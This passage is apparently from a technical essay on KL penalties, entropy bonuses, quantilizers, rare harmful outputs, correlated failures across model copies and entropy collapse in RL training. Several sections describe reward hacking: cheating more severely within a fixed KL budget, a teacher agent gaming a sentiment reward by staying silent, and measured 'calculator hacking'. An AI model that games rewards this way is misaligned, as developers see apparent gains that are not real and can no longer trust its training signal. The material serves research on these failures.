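| Threshold | How often the new policy exceeds it | Average reward | KL divergence from the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 16.5 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 16.5 | 0.00003 |

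The policy in the last row behaves like the base policy 999,999 times out of a million, and its average reward is eleven times higher.

If the heavy tail comes from the error and the true utility has thin tails, a KL divergence near zero also keeps the average true utility near the base policy's. The developer then sees a large improvement in the reward but gets no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, but the policy here is more useless than harmful. It can be much worse than the base policy if rare actions can also do enormous damage, making the losses heavy-tailed too.

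In a second theorem, $V$ and $X$ are independent and both have thin tails, and $V$ has no upper limit. Weakening the penalty then makes the average true utility as high as you like. This result can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true utility follows a bell curve and the reward is right on average at every level of utility. The error is zero except when utility is between −1 and 1, where it has a standard deviation of 2. If we keep only outcomes whose reward is above a threshold, their average true utility goes to zero as the threshold rises. Very high rewards come almost entirely from large errors on mediocre outcomes, because errors of that size are more common than equally large true utilities.

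To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each, and used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts that a chat model had written. The rewards looked thin-tailed, although one of the plots for random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats but raise average reward by only about 0.026. That is a very small gain for that much divergence compared with the policies in the table.

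These tests give some reassurance about the two models, but nobody can search all possible strings, and thin-tailed rewards suggest thin-tailed errors without proving them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that true quality eventually falls when training pushes a small reward model's score too high. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors and true utility depend on each other, whereas the second theorem assumes they are independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training from human feedback has worked.

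The first theorem proves only that bad policies exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that, under an ordinary penalty, the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing. They are more worried about training with a fixed KL budget. An agent that already cheats occasionally can raise its reward without using more of its budget by cheating more severely, but no more often. Limiting the reward's range prevents this but can also distort the goal. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

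### A learned base policy

All of these bounds compare a policy with its base. Developers train a language model's base policy to predict human text, so it only approximates the people they trust. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent can be close to the base policy in KL divergence, and the base policy close to the trusted people, while the agent is far from those people. Suppose the trusted people never delete a customer's records, but the learned base policy gives deletion a probability of 0.5% because its training data are too limited to rule this out. An agent that also deletes records 0.5% of the time has a KL divergence of zero from the base policy, but an infinite one from the people.

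Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that could predict how people act and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that fits the data, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event happens and then maximizes reward. Both programs fit all data from before the event equally well, so if the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program keeps at least about a millionth of the shorter one's weight.

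An agent with a KL penalty can exploit this by waiting for the new event and then behaving as the longer programs predict. Its total KL penalty for doing so is at most about 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, over the rest of its life. The bound doesn't depend on how safe the people were or how much data the imitator has seen. More data helps only by making new events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. People who build self-driving cars have run into a practical version of the problem, because cars keep encountering situations that even the largest datasets don't include.

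No computer can run the ideal imitator, so they also tested a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher talking to a student. The unmodified model wrote the student's lines and also served as the base policy. The agent's reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive, and its total KL budget was 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (pieces of words).

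With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty message tended to get an empty reply, which counted as neutral and scored 0.5 out of 1. Switching to silence used much of the budget, but staying silent then used very little more. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same thing with moderate success. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, preferred the base policy's conversations to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of pairs and to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%.

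A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn an event with a probability of one in 22,000 into a near certainty. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. The agent was therefore probably closer to the model than to the people whose writing the model had learned from. The experiment supports the claim that switching to simple behaviour uses little of the budget, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test the further claim that nearly optimal strategies are simple.

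It also shows why the average KL divergence per token can be misleading. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the divergence per token was lower, but silence was at least as frequent. The agent used divergence on the switch only once and then had more time to benefit from it.

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic base policy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models give actions A, B and C these probabilities:

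| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| Pessimistic base policy | 0.4 | 0.399 | 0 |

The last row sums to 0.799, and with the remaining probability of 0.201 the imitator asks a human for help. If the set contains the true model, the pessimistic policy never gives an action a higher probability than the people would. An agent within a given KL budget of that policy is then also within that budget of the people's behavior. Like maxmin expected utility, this method takes the minimum over a set of distributions, but it applies the caution to the base policy rather than to a mixture of actions. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for large models, and an agent that is often unsure would keep interrupting its supervisors.

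### Why entropy is the wrong measure

None of these bounds mentions the entropy of the policy. The KL divergence does contain it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = -H(\pi) + \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

More entropy lowers the divergence if nothing else changes. But the last term measures how unusual the policy's actions are under the base policy, and it can easily outweigh the entropy.

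If the base policy asks a human before acting 90% of the time, an agent that always asks has zero entropy, yet it makes no action more than 1.11 times as likely. An agent that draws evenly from a thousand actions, each with a base probability of one in a billion, is very unpredictable, but it does only things that the base policy almost never does. The last column of the table gives the highest possible expected harm when the base policy's expected harm is 0.001.

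| Policy | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence from the base (nats) | Largest increase in any probability | Highest possible expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks a human | 0 | 0.105 | 1.11 times | 0.0011 |
| Always takes one action with a base probability of one in a million | 0 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 |
| Draws evenly from a thousand actions, each with a base probability of one in a billion | 10 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 |

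The policies in the last two rows have the same limit on harm, although one is completely predictable and the other is almost impossible to predict. A developer who tracks only a model's entropy during training can't tell whether the model is staying near its base policy.

An entropy bonus implies a uniform base policy, so it keeps the agent close to acting completely at random. That may be acceptable for a robot arm moving a puck around a table. For the purchasing agent, a uniform base policy would give fraud the same probability as any other action, and no one would trust the agent.

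### Tests of entropy-trained agents

Researchers have nevertheless found that agents trained with an entropy bonus often cope better when their surroundings change. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots with and without the bonus and then altered the task. In one test, a robot had to push a puck to a goal, and a new barrier appeared across the usual route. The agent trained without the bonus almost always ran into the barrier, while the agent trained with it had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

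In another test, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the shift in the hole's position that was worst for each agent. Both agents succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the shift was small. Only the entropy-trained agent still succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm, and neither did with larger shifts. The bonus also has to be large. When the researchers knocked the puck aside after 20 steps, only the agent with the largest bonus withstood the bigger disturbances.

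Adding the same amount of noise everywhere to an ordinary policy is a poor substitute for entropy training. In a navigation task, the entropy-trained agent moved precisely near penalized areas and varied its path later, where there was room, and it often got around a new obstacle. An ordinary agent with added noise could also get around the obstacle, but it strayed into the penalized areas.

Their results for changed rewards are less informative than they look. On four simulated control tasks, only the entropy-trained agents did well under the worst reward function in the robust set. But an agent's average reward under that function equals its original expected reward plus its entropy, which is what these agents had trained to maximize. The test confirms that training worked, but it isn't evidence that real errors in a reward function resemble that worst case. The same applies to an earlier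 test by Eysenbach and Levine on ten problems with five actions each, in which the entropy-regularized agent reached the best possible worst-case reward.

The type of disturbance matters as well. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a bonus for random actions tends to spread an agent's behaviour around a single main route, so one large obstacle can still defeat it. They compared it with a bonus for visiting many different states, which encourages several routes. They trained the agents to cross an empty grid, then changed the grid and ran 200 episodes for each of 25 training runs:

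| Change after training | Result |
|---|---|
| A large wall across part of the grid | The state bonus did much better than the action bonus or no bonus |
| Small obstacles scattered evenly | Both bonuses helped, the action bonus slightly more |
| The goal in a new place | The action bonus helped, and the state bonus helped more |

The agents with the state bonus also had a small action bonus to keep training stable, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the state bonus. The advantage also depended on having enough data. When Ashlag and colleagues used only four trial runs for each estimate of how widely the agent travelled, the state bonus was no longer clearly better than the action bonus.

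They also prove that no entropy bonus can exactly match the worst case over a set of changed dynamics. If every action in every state earns the same reward, the agent's total reward is the same whatever the dynamics, so an exact match would require the bonus to be zero. An entropy bonus can still guarantee a minimum performance under changed dynamics, but that minimum may be well below the true worst case. Eysenbach and Levine's guarantee also requires training on a modified, more pessimistic reward, which is hard to compute unless the developer already knows the dynamics well.

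An entropy bonus can even make bad outcomes much worse, because it rewards variety regardless of how risky the added actions are. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, and action B gives either 1,001 or −1,000 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5. An agent that maximizes expected reward always takes A. With an entropy bonus and $\beta = 1$, the agent takes B 38% of the time and receives −1,000 in about 19% of its decisions. Ashlag and colleagues prove that, for any strength of the bonus and any amount you choose, there is a problem in which the bonus worsens the average of the worst outcomes by that amount.

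Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, found that the entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions, can mislead training in control problems that need precise actions, including some that agents learn successfully without the bonus.

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) studied a kind of protection that doesn't require the agent to act randomly after training. They combined an entropy bonus with a penalty for failure. Near a cliff, an agent has fewer safe moves, so it can't collect as much entropy without risking a fall. Training therefore teaches it to stay away from the edge, and a larger bonus makes it stay farther away. After training, they made the agents always take the most probable action and disturbed those actions with noise that had been absent from training. On two standard tasks, balancing a pendulum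 and hopping on one leg, agents trained with larger bonuses avoided failure under stronger noise. Larger bonuses also reduced performance, as the hopper moved more slowly and some versions stood still.

In their set-up, drawing from the policy is more dangerous than taking the most probable action, because a softmax policy with no zero probabilities in its base will eventually step off the cliff. If the penalty for falling is 10 and the two available moves are otherwise equally good, the agent steps off 0.005% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 12% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise raising the penalty along with the entropy bonus. They prove that the most probable action is always safe if the penalty is large enough, although no finite penalty makes the random policy completely safe. For a quantilizer, drawing is safer because it keeps a rare and harmful action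 rare.

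## One draw, many draws and many copies

The limit on a quantilizer's expected harm applies to an average over its possible actions, but each supplier deals with a single action drawn from the policy. If a company makes 50,000 purchases a year using the quantilizer that commits fraud once in 10,000 purchases, it should expect about five frauds a year and has a 0.7% chance of none.

### Rare outputs and repetition

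If a system produces a harmful output with probability $p$ on each call, and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one harmful output in $n$ calls is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

For a harmful output with a probability of one in a million, this gives

| Calls | Expected number of harmful outputs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
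| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The expected number of harmful outputs is close to the chance of at least one only when both are small. If each call independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, a million calls produce one on average, but there is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more.

The same arithmetic limits what a developer can learn from testing. A developer who makes 1,000 test calls and sees nothing harmful can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates of harmful output above 0.3%. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million calls with no harmful output.

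### Forecasting what tests don't reach

Real requests differ in how risky they are, and forecasters can exploit this. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with a particular bad behaviour. This probability can be informative even when every test answer was harmless. They then extrapolate from the riskiest requests in a small sample to the riskiest in a much larger one. Let $p(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for large $n$

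$$-\log p(n) \approx c\,n^{-k},$$

and they fit the constants $c$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest requests in the sample.

Suppose $p(100)$ is one in a million and $p(1{,}000)$ is one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in $n$ lowered $-\log p$ by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, $p(10{,}000)$ is 0.2% and $p(100{,}000)$ is 1.7%.

In their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample. To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence,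 which understates the chance of getting the same information in any wording.

They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is very risky. For example, 100,000 requests that each have a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer will produce about ten such answers.

The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers, and the experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst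 rewording.

Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure rare outputs with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, sample from this altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it on small open models.

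Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried a more direct approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. In the worst miss for GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour called calculator hacking, and the actual rate was 35.2. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall, though the simulation usually did better when a rate had changed substantially. Their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour was about three in 100,000, so they could easily miss a new behaviour that occurs once in a million replies, even though it would occur about ten times in ten million.

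### A thousand copies

Suppose a thousand systems each choose once between two actions, one of which is harmful, and nobody knows which. If every system takes action A, the number of failures is 0 or 1,000. If one coin toss decides for all of them, the number is still 0 or 1,000, but the expected number is 500 whichever action is harmful, so a single toss already provides Raiffa's hedge. If each system tosses its own coin, the expected number is also 500. The maxmin rule for expected harm therefore ranks one shared toss and a thousand separate tosses equally.

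Separate tosses make the total much more predictable. The number of failures has a standard deviation of about 16, so it falls between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. The next table compares this with a shared fixed choice, assuming each action is equally likely to be the harmful one.

| Type of damage | Separate even draws | One shared choice |
|---|---|---|
| Each failure does one unit of damage | Close to 500 units | 0 or 1,000 units, 500 on average |
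| Disaster if at least 600 systems fail | About one chance in 7 billion | 50% |
| Disaster if at least one system fails | Practically certain | 50% |

If the disaster needed only 400 failures, separate draws would make it practically certain. More generally, separate draws help when each additional failure does more damage than the last, for example when casualties overwhelm a hospital. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, separate draws cause about half the expected damage of a shared choice. A shared choice is better when the first few failures do most of the damage, for example when several systems could leak the same secret.

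A coordinator could get the benefit of separate draws without any randomness by assigning 500 systems to each action. Random choice is useful when nobody can do this. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that two copies of a deterministic system with identical instructions always make the same choice, so they fail at any task that requires them to differ. With $n$ options, a system that picks uniformly at random differs from any other system with probability $(n-1)/n$, whatever the other one does.

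The draws also have to be nearly even. In the example with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, the softmax policy took A with probability 57.4%. If each system does the same and A turns out to be harmful, the chance of at least 600 failures is about 5%. That chance rises to over 99.9% if each system takes A with probability 65%. The draws are still independent, but most of the copies fail together because the policy strongly favours the wrong action.

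The same thing can happen with systems that are evenly balanced on average. Suppose something they share, such as training data, tilts them all towards the harmful action on some occasions and away from it on others. If the tilt follows a beta distribution (a standard curve for proportions, bell-shaped in this case), the chance of at least 600 failures is about 3% when the correlation between any two systems' failures is only 0.01, and 28% when it is 0.1.

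### How independent real systems are

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

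They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, so this gap may overstate the harm.

How surprising the agreement is depends on the comparison. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), the excess agreement shrinks a lot, and sometimes reverses, once the analysis allows for some questions being harder than others. But if all the models in a study share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the analysis will hide the dependence it is meant to measure. 600 systems that fail on the same hard case do as much damage as 600 that fail because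 of similar training. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because adding different models may not help if the case is hard for all of them.

Copies of a single model are even less independent. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small open model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The copies' errors had a correlation of $\rho = 0.70$. A standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that $N$ correlated ones are worth is

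$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

which gives about 1.4 for the ten copies. It can never exceed $1/\rho$, and using 40 copies was no more accurate than using five.

More random sampling helped up to a point. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and barely changed accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation was 0.21, but accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. The correlation between different models was 0.40. Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimization, a stage of training that makes preferred answers more likely. In one model whose earlier version was available for comparison, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. These results all come from two-choice questions, many about popular misconceptions, which may exaggerate the correlation.

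The evidence on open-ended answers is more disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar they were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, and answers from different models were nearly as alike. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also score above 0.8, just because they respond to the same request. Pairs from the original study still score above 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither study compared the models with people.

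In the best-known example, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. The rest contained many other ideas, and different prompts made the models' answers more varied. A thousand systems that favoured one answer this strongly would mostly make the same choice, even if each drew separately.

Ballestero and colleagues tested whether models can avoid giving the same answer by asking 16 of them to name things such as a city or a colour. When they told each model to answer differently from another copy of itself, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with about 4% for people given the same task. Pairs of different models matched 9% of the time. The models often explained correctly that they should choose something obscure, but then chose the same obscure thing. Asking them to write a long list and pick from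 it at random helped, as did a higher temperature, but neither these changes nor mixing models brought the overall match rate down to the human level.

These studies don't measure how often deployed systems would take the same harmful action. But the error correlations are well above the 0.1 that gave a 28% chance of mass failure in the example, so a developer shouldn't assume independence without testing for it.

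### Drawing each step or drawing a plan

A single agent on a long task faces a similar choice between drawing at every step and drawing once at the start. Suppose the task has 100 steps, and at each one the agent takes a harmful action with probability 1%. If it draws independently at each step, it takes one harmful action on average, and the chance of at least one is 63%. If it draws once at the start, it has a 1% chance of taking the harmful action at every step and a 99% chance of never taking it. The probability at each step is still 1% and the average number of harmful actions is still one, but the chance of any harm falls to 1%.

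But when this agent goes wrong, it goes wrong all 100 times. If a disaster requires ten harmful actions, its chance is 1% with a single draw and about one in 13 million with a fresh draw for each action. Drawing once instead of each time therefore has the same effect as sharing one choice among copies.

An agent that remembers its actions can get either result by drawing one step at a time. It takes the harmful action with probability 1% at the first step, and then repeats whatever it did. This is a case of Kuhn's theorem. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) sets out the theorem, which says that any random choice among complete plans has a step-by-step equivalent if the agent has perfect recall. Without perfect recall, the equivalence can fail. Suppose an agent wants to go left twice or right twice, with equal probability, but forgets its first turn before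 the second. If it tosses a coin at each turn, it goes once in each direction half the time. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) notes that the theorem relies on unlimited memory, which computers don't have, so it can matter whether a program randomizes its starting state, its actions or its memory updates.

The difference is especially large for quantilizers. Suppose a fraud takes three steps, and human buyers take each step 1% of the time once they have taken the ones before it, so they commit the fraud once in a million purchases. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ that draws a whole plan commits it at most once in 10,000 purchases. If the quantilizer draws each step separately, and the fraudulent step ranks highest each time, it commits the fraud in every purchase. Each step is 100 times as likely as it is for human buyers, so the whole sequence is a million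 times as likely. To keep a 100-step sequence within the original factor of 100, the quantilizer would need $q = 0.955$ at every step, which is hardly different from plain imitation. Drawing a whole plan avoids this problem, as long as the quantilizer doesn't redraw partway through.

Ordinary mistakes accumulate too. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the longest tasks it completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that success rates across different tasks can't establish this. Agents fail early on hard tasks, so the longest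 runs are mostly on easy ones, and the average risk falls even if the risk within each task is constant.

Mistakes also tend to cluster. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a software agent's next step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. At these rates, about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run. If errors at that rate were independent, 63% of 20-step runs would contain at least one. With clustering, 46% of runs that start from a correct step contain an error, but a run with one error is more likely to have several.

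An agent that can correct its mistakes does much better on long tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent that makes an error at 3% of its steps, after which each further step has a 5% chance of ending in failure. Without recovery, it survives 100 steps about 10% of the time. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step after an error, it survives about 60% of the time. This only works for mistakes that the agent can undo. It can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it usually can't get back a payment to a thief.

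### When to randomize across a population

The case for separate draws is strongest when we could bear to lose some systems but not most of them. Suppose a thousand water utilities must choose between two control programs, and one program has an unknown fault that stops the pumps. Separate draws would keep about half the pumps running. The working utilities could then supply their neighbours and show the others which program to use. If every utility failed, the loss might be permanent, so the risk of irreversible harm can be a reason to randomize.

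If the harm shows up quickly, though, a trial is better than a thousand separate coin tosses. Ten utilities could try each program first, and the other 980 could then install the one that works. That would cause ten failures, compared with about 500 if every utility tossed its own coin. Randomizing is more useful when all the utilities have to choose at once, or when the fault would appear only after they had all chosen.

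The case against separate draws is strongest when a single failure does permanent damage, such as releasing a pathogen, because every draw is then another chance of disaster. Suppose a thousand systems each make a thousand decisions a day, with a one in a million chance of the fatal action each time. With independent draws, the chance of disaster on the first day is 63%. If all the systems faced the same decisions and used the same random numbers, it would be 0.1%, although all thousand would then take the fatal action together. Sharing random numbers is a large improvement if one failure is as bad as a thousand, but the chance of disaster would still reach about 67% over three years. If the developer can identify the fatal action in advance, blocking it is much safer. If nobody knows which of two actions is fatal, and the systems can safely wait, they should take neither until someone finds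 out.

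## Where an AI system's randomness comes from and what its removal changes

A quantilizer randomizes because its designer built it to. A language model's answers vary because of a combination of factors, which different people control.

### Sources of variation in a language model

Some of the variation comes from the text the model learned from. Developers first train a model to predict the next token of human writing. If 60% of writers continue a certain sentence with "tea" and 40% with "coffee", the model minimizes its prediction error by assigning probabilities of 60% and 40%. This split reflects how writers differ, and nobody chose it, although the developer chose the texts. It is not a response to ambiguity or to limits on computing, and a model with unlimited computing power would still predict 60/40.

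In later training, developers can add an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Either one makes the final policy equivalent to a hedge against some set of altered rewards, and Brekelmans and colleagues show how the base policy and the strength of the penalty determine that set. The bonus or penalty is a response to ambiguity if the developer chose its strength to match how wrong the rewards might be, but developers often have other reasons for adding it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the entropy bonus as a way to encourage exploration during training, which is neither a hedge nor a way to save effort.

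The sampling temperature $T$ changes the trained probabilities when the model is in use:

$$\pi_T(a) \propto \pi(a)^{1/T}.$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay as they are. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most probable token, which gives greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature sharpens the base policy as well as the rewards, whereas raising the inverse temperature $\beta$ of the softmax policy scales only the rewards. Suppose the base policy takes action A 20% of the time, A's reward is 1 higher than the alternative's, and $\beta = 1$, so that the trained policy takes A 40% of the time. Training with $\beta = 2$ would have raised this to 65%. Sampling the trained policy at $T = 0.5$ instead lowers it to 32%, and greedy decoding never takes A, although A is the better action.

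Model developers now often fix the temperature, which application builders could usually set until recently. According to OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic removed this setting in Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change. A user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* posted an error message indicating that the model accepts only the default value of 1. A fixed temperature of 1 doesn't change with how uncertain the rewards are or how hard the question is.

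Even greedy decoding doesn't make a model fully deterministic. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can decide which one the model picks. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that continues with "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another. An analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found that the main cause is varying server load, which changes how many requests the server processes together (the batch size) and therefore the order of the additions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processors and batch sizes and found that 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminates the problem. This randomness comes from saving computation,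 but it differs from inattention because the rounding errors carry no information about the question.

Limited reasoning is a closer match. A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers, and different lines of reasoning can lead to different answers, much as different test results lead the mechanic to different repairs. Users can often choose how much reasoning to pay for. OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists six levels of effort for GPT-5.6, from "none" to "max", and recommends the higher ones only where they produce a measured gain in quality. Weighing that gain against the cost of more reasoning is roughly the trade-off in rational inattention, except that the user makes it instead of the model.

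### How training removes entropy

The spread that a model learns from human text shrinks when developers train it by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply early in training whenever developers did nothing to preserve it. According to Ericsson's (2025) summary of the paper, in eleven models trained without a KL penalty, entropy had fallen by 73% after 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance.

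Later work found the same pattern. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the entropy of a mathematics model fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps. The search agent's entropy in *What Broke & Why* (2026) fell more slowly, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

The cause lies in which actions the training reinforces. A model computes a score for each action, called a logit, and the action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. If a training step changes the logits by small amounts $\delta(a)$, entropy changes by about

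$$-\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi\big(\log \pi(a),\,\delta(a)\big).$$

The covariance is positive when training mostly raises the logits of actions that were already likely. For a policy that takes A 90% of the time and B 10%, entropy is 0.325 nats. Raising A's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy to 0.306, and raising B's by 0.1 increases it to 0.345. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, because the answers the models were already likely to give tended to be the ones that earned rewards. *ENVS* (2026) points out that the effect compounds, because each step trains on samples from a policy that has already narrowed.

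Training can also eliminate variety that does no harm. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by method X 60% of the time and by method Y 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 20%. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each logit changes in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.8, so both methods have an advantage of 0.2. With a step size of 1, X's logit rises by 0.12 and Y's by only 0.04, because the model uses X more often. X goes from 3 times as likely as Y to 3.25 times, although the two methods are equally good. X keeps gaining on Y as long as some answers are wrong. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have observed this kind of collapse in several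 fields.

Training details also affect the collapse. Developers usually clip updates, which limits how far a single batch of answers can move a token's probability. Jin and colleagues found that relaxing the upper limit, so that rare tokens in successful answers could gain more probability, prevented the collapse and increased entropy. Less varied training data made the collapse worse, as did reusing each batch for more updates under the standard limits.

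Cui and colleagues fitted performance $R$ to entropy $H$ with the formula

$$R = b - a\,e^{H},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and data set. They concluded that models trade entropy for performance, and that performance reaches its ceiling of $b - a$ when no entropy is left. But this formula describes training without countermeasures. Jin and colleagues used an adjustable entropy bonus to keep a model's entropy near its starting level, and its accuracy on a mathematics contest still rose, eventually passing that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. Cui and colleagues' own remedy penalizes only the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation of a training library, this kept entropy more than ten times higher and raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2.

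An ordinary KL penalty also preserves variety, but how much it harms performance depends on the task. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, which helps only if that starting point was good. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a small model trained with a strong penalty kept most of its variety on a planning task and solved 82.5% of the problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the model trained with the same penalty solved only 20.7% within eight attempts, compared with 81.6% for a method that had the model practise its earlier solutions.

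A model's entropy can fall without reducing the variety among its correct answers. Suppose a model uses two correct methods 20% of the time each and makes six different mistakes 10% of the time each. Its entropy is 2.9 bits. If training eliminates the mistakes and leaves the two methods equally common, entropy falls to 1 bit. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found that models usually had higher token entropy in failed attempts than in successful ones. They recommend checking which uncertainty has disappeared instead of tracking the total.

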